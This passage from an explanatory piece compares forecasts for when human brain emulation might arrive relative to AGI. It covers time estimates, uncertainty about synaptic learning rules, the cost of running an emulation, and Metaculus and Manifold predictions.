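These add up to between 7 and 20 months if nothing serious goes wrong. The author concludes that emulation would probably take at least about a year after AGI, and possibly several. The learning rules are the greatest uncertainty, because researchers can't yet watch individual synapses throughout a living brain for days, and small chemical differences can alter memory and personality. Emulating an individual faithfully requires this work, but a team that needed only a few minutes of plausible behaviour could skip much of it, so the threshold affects the date even when a very capable AI is doing the research.

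Schons's view of how much AI would help is more doubtful than the memo's. He expects AI to greatly speed up some parts of the work, but there are dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. The two views are closer than they look, because the memo's estimate assumes AI far more capable than Schons was considering and enough money to build thousands of microscopes at once.

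That money might never come. The memo estimates that an early emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and considers it unlikely that emulations will ever compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. If so, nobody would need to build one to do accounting. This may be one reason the Metaculus date for a full human emulation is as late as 2073. Its forecasters may also expect AGI later than the memo does, or think that the remaining biology will take longer.

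The odds change considerably when the question assumes no AGI. Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053*, which requires an emulation that appears to behave like a human brain, stood at 38%, though only a handful of people had traded on it. One commenter, who linked to the 2014 paper by Eth and colleagues as his own work, wrote that he had become much more pessimistic about emulation arriving before AGI.
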